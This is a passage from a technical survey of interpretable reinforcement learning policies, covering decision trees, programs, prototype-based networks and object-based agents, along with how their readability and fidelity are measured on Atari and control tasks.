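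Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses "program" to mean a policy that a person can understand and a computer can run, written in a programming language with conditions and loops. A program can compare the positions of two objects in one line, such as "if the tiger is lower than the antelope, move up". It can also repeat a sequence of actions or do arithmetic.

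Methods for finding programs follow the same two routes as those for trees. Some search for a program that imitates a trained network, or alternate between improving a network and finding the program closest to it. Others search for a program directly. A richer language allows many more policies, which makes the search harder, so researchers usually restrict the language to a small set of commands chosen for the task. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed an early system of this kind even on cart-pole. The survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 27 works that use decision trees as policies and 8 that use programs.

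### Which route to choose, and where trees stop working

The table compares the routes. A tree with eight leaves has 15 nodes.

| Method | Tree size | Return | Computing time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 3 to 9,757 nodes | Perfect on Pong and cart-pole, 96% of the network's on half-cheetah | Up to 38 minutes in Vos and Verwer's tests, plus training the teacher | A teacher and a simulator |
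| Hardened soft trees | 16.5 nodes on average | Often far below the soft tree | Similar to a neural network | A simulator |
| SYMPOL | 50.5 nodes on average | Equal to the network's on cart-pole, far below on lunar lander | Under 30 seconds for a million steps | A fast simulator |
| OMDT | 15 nodes | Provably the best for its size in 7 of 13 tasks | Two seconds to more than two hours | A full list of states and transitions |
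| SPOT | 15 or 31 nodes | Higher than OMDT's in 5 to 7 of 9 tasks | One hour | A full list of states and transitions |

For a small task with known rules, OMDT is the best choice because it can show how much performance a readable tree loses. Distillation is better if a computer will check the tree, since its size then matters less. If people have to read the tree and only a simulator is available, SYMPOL has the best evidence among the methods that train small trees from the start.

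Pruning may be a competitive alternative. Ringer and Tokic's tree with 32 leaves scored 206 in lunar lander, while Marton and colleagues' distilled trees with at most 32 leaves scored −197. The comparison is inconclusive because the two experiments used different teachers and different engine controls. Even neural networks' scores vary widely between papers, with results of 87.7, 149 and 241 on the standard version of lunar lander.

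OMDT and SPOT cannot be applied directly to tasks with continuous states, such as lunar lander. Rounding helps little because eight quantities, each rounded to one of ten values, give 100 million possible states, more than 10,000 times as many as in SPOT's largest test.

The other methods can handle continuous states but struggle when good control depends on precise combinations of many quantities. Even with 1,024 leaves, Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, where the network scored 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot, where the network scored 3,917. More leaves would probably bring the trees closer to the networks, but trees this size are already too large to read.

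Finally, a tree needs features that people can understand. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software had extracted from the screen. For tasks that provide only images, some researchers use a separate program to find objects in the pixels, then build trees that use those objects as features.

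## Policies that compare a situation with stored examples

A decision tree for driving would need variables such as the car's speed and the sharpness of the next bend, but a camera provides only pixels. A policy can work without these variables by comparing the whole scene with a few stored scenes and acting according to the ones that match. The matching scenes then serve as the explanation. For example, the car steers left because the road ahead resembles a stored left-hand bend.

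### Replacing the last layer of a trained agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, build such a policy around an agent that already works. In many neural policies, an encoder turns the state into a list of numbers, z, and a simple last layer computes the actions from it:

action = W·z + b

W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Kenny and colleagues' Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer with comparisons:

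1. People choose example states for each action. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the code's documentation, lists four for a racing game: right turn, left turn, accelerate and brake.
2. People also set the weights that link the examples to the actions.
3. For each example, a small network of its own converts z into a new list of numbers.
4. PW-Net measures the distance between this list and the example's numbers, and turns it into a similarity score with ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula.
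5. Each action is the weighted sum of its examples' scores.

Training adjusts only the small networks in step 3 to make PW-Net's actions match the original agent's in recorded states. This is distillation, as in VIPER, except that the student reuses most of the teacher's network. Because each example covers a whole scene, the explanation doesn't show which part mattered.

### One driving decision

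Suppose that the car reaches a left-hand bend. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). With invented distances and weights, and ε at 0.0001, PW-Net might compute:

| Example | Squared distance | Similarity score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.16 | 1.98 | −0.5 (steering) | −0.99 |
| Right turn | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.5 (steering) | 0.14 |
| Accelerate | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.5 (accelerator) | 0.63 |
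| Brake | 9.00 | 0.11 | 0.5 (brake) | 0.05 |

The steering output is −0.99 + 0.14 = −0.85, so the car turns sharply left while accelerating and barely braking. Without the left-turn match, the car would drift slightly right, because the poor right-turn match still adds 0.14.

The accelerator depends on a single example, so its score is the output divided by the weight. If the original agent would press the accelerator to 0.63, training pushes this score towards 1.25, whatever the road looks like. The score is therefore another way of expressing how hard the agent accelerates, not an independent measure of how much the road resembles the picture. With several examples per action, the scores would also show how the network divides the action among them.

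### Chosen and learned examples

Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapper does not worsen an agent's performance. In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco compare the wrapper with the original agents, and with versions that learn their examples, in a racing game and Pong. They measure error as the average squared difference between a version's actions and the original agent's.

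| Policy | Racing return | Racing error | Pong return | Same action in Pong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.4 | – | 11.9 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.6 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 88.9 |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.4 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 88.1 |
| Learned, projection at the end | 112.1 | 343.80 | 8.9 | 84.8 |
| Learned, repeated projection | 112.0 | 2.88 | 10.0 | 81.7 |

PW-Net matched the original agent in the racing game but scored about a point lower in Pong, where a perfect score is 21. It chose a different action from the original agent in about one Pong state in nine. Many of these differences may be harmless, since the game has six actions but the paddle only moves up and down, so several actions must have the same effect.

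The last two versions learn both the examples and the weights, and use one small network for all examples. They earned about half the return in the racing game. An error of 343.80 means that outputs were typically off by about 18, far more than the full steering range of −1 to 1. But the return was the same as with an error of 2.88, probably because the game caps extreme inputs.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reports an even worse racing return of −10.2 for learned examples, which it attributes to training the examples and the policy together. But Shared-PW-Net, Borzillo and colleagues' own design, also trains them together and matches the original agent's performance. It gives each action several slots and fills them from a common pool of examples, as ProtoPool does for bird species. After the first ten passes through the data, projection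 replaces each learned example with a recorded state every two passes.

Borzillo and colleagues also group the states in which the agent takes each action and use the centres of the groups as starting points for the examples. With four examples and two slots per action, this raised the racing return from 211.5 to 219.2. With six examples and two slots, random starting points gave 219.1. In Pong, starting from the centres helped in two of four configurations. The starting points therefore cannot explain most of the gap to the simpler learned versions, and the pool and its slots are the likelier cause.

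Learned examples are harder to interpret than those in PW-Net, where a person has already decided what each picture stands for. One Shared-PW-Net with six examples used a left-hand bend for both steering and accelerating, and two right-hand bends for both steering and braking. The reader has to infer what each example stands for from the learned weights.

### Letting an algorithm choose the examples

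People can pick a picture of a left turn, but few could pick a typical state of a simulated humanoid from a list of numbers, especially when it has 17 motor controls. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold* automates the choice and then trains PW-Net as before:

1. Run the original agent and record each encoded state with its action.
2. Give each state one label, the action with the strongest output.
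3. Train a one-layer network to map the encoded states into a space of 50 dimensions, along with one movable point, or proxy, per action.
4. For each action, take the recorded state nearest to its proxy as the example.

Two loss terms shape the space in step 3. The first pulls states towards the proxy of their own action and pushes them away from the other proxies. (The printed formula has the signs reversed, presumably by mistake.) The second is meant to preserve the shape of the data, on the assumption that the states lie near a manifold, a curved surface whose small regions are almost flat. An average of several states can lie off this surface and resemble no state that the agent encounters.

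The method builds each flat region from a state and its neighbours, and adds a further neighbour only if a three-dimensional flat region still describes all of them well. For two states, o is the distance from one to the other's region and p is the distance along that region. Their similarity is

s = 1/(1 + o²)⁴ × 1/√(1 + p)

with typical settings, averaged over both directions. The cost then pushes their distance in the new space towards 2(1 − s). Two states one unit apart along a region have a similarity of 0.71 and a target distance of 0.59. If one lies a unit off the other's region instead, the similarity is 0.06 and the target distance 1.88.

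The table shows returns in all six tasks. In acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing itself upwards.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Humanoid standing up | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Lunar lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |

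Choosing examples automatically preserves performance, but these returns are weak evidence of the examples' quality. For the humanoid and acrobot, the PW-Net column uses the average state for each action, with no human choice, and it does almost as well. Only Pong shows a clear difference. The paper suggests that examples help the wrapper generalise better than the original agent, but it doesn't test this, and training rewards the wrapper only for copying that agent.

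Two baselines scored surprisingly low in lunar lander. Examples chosen by k-means, a standard grouping method, scored −423.4. That score is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the methods differ only in how they choose examples, because k-means with one group per action would produce the same average states that worked for the humanoid. VIPER's trees scored −423.2, whereas Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees exceeded 200 on a version of the same task.

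### Whether people anticipate failures

In Kenny and colleagues' user study, people had better-calibrated trust and performed better on their task with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or an unexplained black box. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on an agent when it is about to succeed and doubt it when it is about to fail. Because PW-Net also did better than other explanations, its benefit is less likely to come from simply adding a picture.

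In the racing-car study in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold*, the only control group received no explanation. Its members read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations, while the other group saw the automatically chosen examples. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the ordinary game but failed in the ten from a modified game with new kinds of road and red obstacles.

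The two groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. The examples helped only in the modified scenes, where the group without examples tended to overestimate safety. But all the ordinary scenes were safe and all the modified ones were unsafe, so participants could do well just by noticing that a scene looked unusual. Pictures of ordinary roads would help them notice this even if the network never used those pictures. Showing a control group random frames from the ordinary game would test this explanation, as would adding unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely.

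Participants also rated how well the pictures represented each action. They rated the automatic choices about as highly as the human choices for accelerating, but slightly preferred the human choices for the other actions.

### Situations that look different but call for the same action

Unlike PW-Net, which needs access to the agent's encoder, *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) needs only recordings of what the agent saw and did. It trains a separate network on 30,000 pairs of observations and actions to predict the agent's actions from similarities to stored states. The paper describes this network as a post hoc explainer.

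In *Super Mario Bros.*, the player jumps over both pipes and holes, although they look nothing alike. Ragodos and colleagues distinguish visual similarity from scenario similarity, which means that the agent takes the same action in two states for similar reasons. ProtoX learns visual similarity first, then scenario similarity. In the first stage, its encoder learns to place frames close together if they are near in time and have the same action, and to separate frames that have different actions or are far apart in time. This groups many views of Mario jumping over a hole.

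A further layer, A, then adjusts the space while ProtoX learns to predict actions. Its penalty is

‖AᵀA − I‖²

where I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. The penalty is zero if A only rotates the space, which preserves every distance. Small departures let the pipe move closer to the hole without undoing what the encoder learned about appearance. Hoffmann and colleagues treated high scores for dissimilar-looking patches as a fault in image classifiers. In ProtoX such scores are intended, but readers still have to work out what the two pictures have in common.

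ProtoX begins with more examples than it needs. After projection, many are identical, and merging them reduced one Mario model from 350 examples to 17. The table compares ProtoX with an ordinary network trained on the same recordings. The last two columns cover only moments when the agent changes its action, which are a harder test because a model could often be right at other times by repeating the previous action.

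| Game | Examples | ProtoX agrees (%) | Ordinary network agrees (%) | ProtoX, at changes (%) | Ordinary network, at changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95 | 95 | 84 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96 | 98 | 87 | 99 |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 17 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 12 | 95 | 99 | 89 | 99 |

At these changes, which are often what most needs explaining, ProtoX explains the wrong action in 6% to 16% of cases. VIPER chose the same action as the agent in only 45% of Pong states, but low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor play.

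Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to diagnose a Mario agent that never jumps and dies at the first enemy. ProtoX matched the collision to a frame from the start of the game, when the path was clear. When the researchers covered patches of that frame, only patches of sky affected the similarity. They conclude that the agent looks only at the sky. But the test measures what ProtoX uses, and ProtoX hardly needs to detect enemies to imitate an agent that never jumps. It could ignore them even if the agent's own network did not.

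### Examples in the policy from the start

*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour et al., 2020) trains an interpretable policy directly, without an imitation step. The policy consists of several simple experts, each tied to a prototypical state, and its actions depend on how close the current state is to these prototypes. A neural network estimates returns during training, but the policy itself stays readable.

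Akrour and colleagues require every prototype to be a state from the agent's own recorded runs. When they let gradient descent place the prototypes freely, it produced points outside the range of possible states, which made the experts much harder to interpret. Choosing among recorded states is a discrete problem, so they combined a discrete search for prototypes with gradual updates to the rest of the policy. The resulting policies achieved returns that approached those of neural policies on several tasks with continuous actions. HKHLR, a German centre for high-performance computing, notes in its description of the group's earlier work that readable policies often require a more complex algorithm and more computation.

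The policy measures straight-line distance between states, which anyone can check but which may not suit complex tasks. The choice of units can change which stored state is closest. Suppose a cart is 0.1 metres from the centre of its track and its pole leans by 1°. One stored state has the cart at the centre and a lean of 4°, and another has the cart at 1 metre and a lean of 1°. In metres and degrees, the squared distances are 9.01 and 0.81, so the second state is closer. In centimetres and degrees, they are 109 and 8,100, so the first is closer. Akrour and colleagues suggest learning the distance measure while keeping it interpretable, or first describing the state in meaningful terms.

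### Interpretable by design, or post hoc

Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design". *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold* calls PW-Net's interpretability post hoc, and describes its own method the same way because that method works on a fixed, pre-trained policy. But it also describes prototype networks in general as inherently interpretable.

When PW-Net controls the car, its similarity scores and weights are the last steps of the computation that produces the action, so the explanation is faithful to those steps. If the original agent keeps control and PW-Net runs beside it, the explanation describes only PW-Net's imitation of the agent. In about one of every nine Pong states, PW-Net would then explain an action the agent did not take.

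ProtoPNet also takes most of its backbone from an existing classifier, so reusing a black box's encoder doesn't settle whether PW-Net is "interpretable by design". But ProtoPNet's training then reshapes the backbone around the prototypes, whereas PW-Net leaves its encoder unchanged. The term therefore fits PW-Net's final weighted sum when PW-Net is in control, but not the whole agent. It fits Akrour and colleagues' policy better, because that policy computes distances from the state's own numbers and the agent uses it while learning.

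### What a matching example leaves out

A match shows which stored situation the policy treats as similar to the current one, and which action goes with it. If the policy matches a car heading for an obstacle to a stored picture of an open road, the mismatch is a useful warning. As in ProtoPNet, the match doesn't show which feature made the two situations similar. It could be the road's edge or the colour of the grass.

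Like the two-leaf insulin policy, a policy that compares a situation with stored examples shows only what the agent will do, not why the action is good. A policy trained to imitate a bad agent would give equally clear examples of bad actions.

Sometimes the picture doesn't show the reason for an action. Ragodos and colleagues found this in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at approaching enemies. Their agent had learned to fire before an enemy appeared on the screen, so some of ProtoX's examples show a submarine firing with no enemy in view.

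## Policies that see the screen as named objects

A rule about named objects, such as "the ball is above my paddle, so move up", can show which part of the scene prompted an action, which a match with a stored scene cannot. An agent that sees only pixels must first find the objects and calculate relations between them, such as distance. A small tree or a set of logical rules can then choose the action. Researchers call this approach relational reinforcement learning, and Saulières notes that the relations an agent relies on can also explain its behaviour. Most recent tests use Atari games, whose screens contain a few simple objects.

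### From objects to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A SCoBot adapts the concept bottleneck model to reinforcement learning and works in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each has a class (such as "ball"), a current and a previous position, a size and a colour.
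2. A relation extractor applies a fixed list of functions to the objects, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree tests the resulting numbers and picks an action.

Suppose the ball moves in one step from (76, 98) to (80, 101), measured in pixels from the top left corner, and the agent's paddle has a vertical coordinate of 121. The ball's speed is √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels per step, and it is now 20 pixels above the paddle. A tree could move the paddle up whenever the ball is more than 8 pixels above it. In a real example from the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

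People write the functions used in the second step. In the third, a small neural network learns to act on the relations, and VIPER distils it into a tree. In the main experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of extracting them from the pixels.

Users can guide a SCoBot by removing objects, properties, relations or actions before training. They can also add a reward based on the relations:

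extra reward = Σ α · g

Here g is the value of a relation and α is its weight. With a weight of −0.1 on the distance between paddle and ball, the agent loses 2 points for a gap of 20 pixels.

### Scores against neural agents

The table compares SCoBots with neural networks that learned from pixels. Each agent trained on 20 million frames.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Neural network | Human |
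|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Even without guidance, SCoBots did about as well as the networks or better in every game. But the networks had to find the objects themselves, and the same kind of network did much better on an older version of the games with different settings, scoring 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

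Some of the guided scores depend on the extra rewards. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this, and the final score was 83% of the way from random play to the human score. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided agents punched monkeys and never finished the level, while guided agents, which were rewarded for getting closer to the baby, did finish it. These cases show that named objects make it easier to write a useful reward. They are weaker evidence about trees, since a neural network could learn from the same reward.

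### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse and colleagues traced an unguided SCoBot's path through its tree and found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

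Nothing had suggested that neural agents had the same problem, since their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the neural agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, which earns −20.7 in the ordinary game.

The drop shows that both kinds of agent depended on seeing the opponent. It doesn't prove that the neural agents ignored the ball, because a missing paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar. Many agents also did badly in a second modified game, which avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball.

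To correct the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could then play with or without a visible opponent. In the ordinary game they scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the correction, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing the shortcut did not hurt performance in the ordinary game, so nobody could have detected the shortcut from that score. It was visible in the tree, where the opponent's paddle appeared by name, but someone still had to notice that this was odd and test it.

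### When a network has to find the objects

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) consider it unfair to compare agents that get objects from the game's memory with agents that see pixels. They built the first SCoBots with a learned detector. A network learns without labels to redraw each frame from separate objects and a background, so it must encode each object's position and appearance. A grouping algorithm then sorts the objects into classes. These SCoBots choose actions by a vote among if-then rules extracted from a trained network, rather than with a tree.

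The researchers tried four configurations per game. The object-based rows below show the one in which rules with the learned detector did best.

| Policy | Source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Game's memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural network | Learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | Game's memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules | Learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Neural network | None (pixels only) | 16.4 | 90.3 |

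In Boxing, most of the loss came from the detector. In Pong, the learned detector lowered the score only slightly in this configuration, but the rules scored between −7.6 and −3.2 in the other three, so the score of 14.4 depends heavily on the configuration. Grandien and colleagues also admit that the rules are hard to read. There are many of them, their conditions are long, and rules that recommend different actions can apply at once.

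They did not train an agent for Skiing, where the detector correctly identified only about four of the five objects on average and labelled many trees as the player. With such a detector, the explanation "the flag is more than 15 pixels from the player" could describe the calculation accurately and still be wrong about the screen, because the "player" could be a tree.

Delfosse and colleagues had tested milder errors by hiding each object 5% of the time and shifting positions by a few pixels. Agents that used a neural network to choose actions still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But random errors like these are probably easier to cope with than a detector that repeatedly confuses the same two objects.

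### Rules in logic

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) represents policies as weighted logical rules. In GetOut, one of the paper's test games, the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. A rule might be "go right if you do not have the key and the key is on your right".

The NUDGE system starts with a short rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the rules that agree best with a trained neural agent, then adjusts their weights by reinforcement learning. Each condition has a probability instead of a strict yes or no. If "no key" has a probability of 0.9 and "key on the right" has a probability of 0.8, multiplying them gives the rule a strength of 0.72 before weighting.

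The rules' weights matter as much as their wording. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66, but the same rules with equal weights scored 0.51, no better than random play at 0.57. Someone who read the rules without their weights would misjudge how the agent behaves.

On Atari, NUDGE beat a neural agent in Asterix, scoring 6,259, and roughly matched one in Freeway, scoring 21.4. An expert had supplied the candidate rules for both games, and the objects came from OCAtari.

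NUDGE also scored higher than neural agents when the games changed. In a game where a fish must eat smaller fish, the researchers changed the deciding feature from size to colour and edited NUDGE's rules to match, but did not adapt the neural agent. NUDGE scored 3.26 and the neural agent −0.37. The comparison is fairer in Loot, where the researchers changed the colours of the chests without editing the rules. NUDGE scored 5.63 and the neural agent 0.83.

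### Programs that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distils a neural agent into a short Python program of if-else tests. Each test can use either one feature or the difference between two, so a program can compare the heights of two objects in one test, which the tree for the tiger and the antelope could not do.

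With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the neural agents in six of eight Atari games, again using objects from the game's memory. Without the differences, no tree came close to the neural agents. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's weighting of important states had little effect on the original Atari Pong, contrary to Bastani and colleagues' result. Kohler and colleagues suggest the tests on differences may be one reason.

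Users can correct these programs without any retraining:

- **Pong:** The program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball's height. The program then played the ordinary game equally well and no longer did worse when the opponent stopped moving.
- **Seaquest:** The player is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent had learned to shoot enemies because that earned the reward. One added line told the submarine to surface whenever it detected a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

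In Tennis, no program with up to 64 nodes matched the neural agent. Kohler and colleagues split the game by which side of the net the player was on and distilled a 32-node program for each side. The pair did better than a single 64-node program.

In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy higher for ease of understanding and trust than the policies of SCoBots, NUDGE and a fourth method. These ratings are opinions, and no one from outside the field took part.

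The difference between two features is easy to understand when both are positions on a screen, because it is a distance, but it can be obscure for other kinds of features. Kohler and colleagues also distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies set amounts on set days, into a program. The program chose the same action as the expert every time, but a farmer would find the original schedule easier to follow, because one of the program's tests subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −39.5.

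### Simplified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. People handle such changes easily, but deep agents consistently failed, whichever algorithm had trained them. Agents that used objects and symbolic rules adapted better, though not as well as people. Named objects therefore help an agent adapt, but an agent that has them can still learn shortcuts. The unguided SCoBots, for example, had the position of every object in Pong and still learned to follow the wrong paddle.

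### What the list of objects leaves out

An object-based policy can use only the objects and relations that its designers provide. Kohler and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, where the agent cannot learn to surface when oxygen runs low if the list of objects omits the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, but a detector may treat the walls as background. Even if it detected them, the distance between the player and a ghost would not show whether a wall stood between them. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a method for finding paths, which people would also have to design.

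Giving a program every feature leaves too many possible tests. Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs whose difference a program could test. INTERPRETER removes features that never change during training, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. But if a game has a ladder that never moves in training, the program will ignore the ladder's position and be unable to respond if a later version of the game moves it.

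### Readable boundaries without named objects

SILVER with RL-guided labelling avoids the need for a list of objects by working with a neural network's own features. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, apply it to trained agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner:

1. A convolutional network compresses the screen into 16 numbers.
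2. Shapley values estimate how much each number contributed to the agent's choice in each recorded state.
3. The method sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions, based on these values. For each pair of groups, it picks a state about equally far from the centres of both. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions give 36 of these boundary states, and Road Runner's 18 give 153.
4. The trained agent chooses an action in each boundary state, and a decision tree or a regression formula learns to predict these choices.

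The original SILVER handled only two actions and inferred the labels from the groups. Getting the labels from the agent instead, as in step 4, lets the method handle more actions.

Qian and Zhao measure fidelity as the share of states in which the readable model and the agent choose the same action. A logistic regression reached 82.9% fidelity in Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. A decision tree in Road Runner reached only 54.7% but scored higher than the agent it imitated. The tree may be a good policy, but it explains the agent poorly because the two choose different actions in almost half of the states.

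People can read the boundaries only as arithmetic. One tree for Ms. Pac-Man first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's action in several states. The study tested whether people could follow the branches, which they could do without knowing whether the agent was fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning and plan to use vision-language models to get features that people can name.

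## What a readable policy says about behaviour over time

A reader may want to know which action a policy takes now, what will happen if it keeps acting, and why those actions earn reward. Participants in Qian and Zhao's study only had to work out the action. A decision tree or short program is enough for that, but answering the other two questions also requires facts from outside the policy.

### A policy of two lines

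Suppose a robot moves on a grid with four columns and three rows. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the top right corner. Its policy is:

1. If you are not in the last column, move right.
2. Otherwise, move up.

A reader can immediately tell from the two-line policy which action the robot will take on any square. To predict where the robot will end up, the reader also needs to know the environment's dynamics, the rules by which an action leads to the next state. On an ordinary floor, the robot moves right three times and up twice, and reaches the exit. If the third square of the bottom row is a slope that returns the robot to the start, the same policy makes it loop forever.

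The reason for going right first depends on the reward. Suppose the exit pays 10 points and each move costs 1. These are the undiscounted returns of two routes on the ordinary floor:

| Extra cost | Right, then up | Up, then right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 8 points on the square above the start | 5 | −3 |
| 8 points on the bottom right square | −3 | 5 |

If no square carries an extra penalty, neither route is better. If the square above the start carries one, the reason to go right is to avoid that square, which the robot never enters and the policy doesn't mention. If the bottom right square carries the penalty, the policy is wrong, even though it is just as easy to read.

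Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action, and places readable trees and programs in the first group. But a reader can't work out the sequence of events from the policy alone. Bastani and colleagues needed the physics of toy Pong as well as the decision tree to prove that the paddle never misses.

Splitting the expected return into parts can show why a course of action earns reward. The return of −3 in the table is the sum of 10 for the exit, −5 for the moves and −8 for the penalty square. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* takes a similar approach to drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its agent learns separate values for a drug's benefit and its safety, and predicts eight outcomes, including death and septic shock. The AUROC was 0.852 for predicting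 death in intensive care and 0.923 for predicting dialysis. These figures measure how well the agent ranks patients by risk, not whether following its advice would lower that risk.

### Measuring readability

Researchers usually measure a tree's readability by its depth, the largest number of tests that any decision takes, or by its number of nodes. Trees with the same number of nodes can differ in depth. A balanced tree with eight leaves needs three tests per decision, while a rule list with eight leaves may need seven. Counting arithmetic operations allows comparisons with other kinds of model. The most direct measure is to give people a state and record how long they take to predict the policy's action and how often they are right, but such studies are expensive.

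Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements to use in place of human readers. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to represent the effort of working out that action, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy into plain Python that does one operation after another, because optimised software can hide the difference between a small policy and a large one.

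One of their examples is a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which a car must get out of a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight up. For position x and velocity v, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.01, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes the way it is already moving, which builds up speed until it can climb out. A reader could miss this strategy even after correctly calculating the decision for one state, which takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

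Kohler and colleagues distilled neural agents for 16 tasks into about 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine features) and small neural networks. The distilled policies almost always matched the original agents on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The kind that best balanced return and readability varied by task; it was a small network in lunar lander and a tree in Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers. Of the task features they examined, the number of quantities in the state best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

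The ranking also depended on the measure. Trees took less time per action than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Kohler and colleagues argue that these measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. They tested no people, and the agreement is loose because only time per action consistently favours trees. At least two of those user studies also concerned classifiers, where a reader follows one decision, whereas a person checking an agent might have to read its policy at every step. Kohler and colleagues therefore also added up the computing time over whole episodes, which did not change the trade-offs. But this total depends on how long an episode lasts, and so on how well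 the agent plays.

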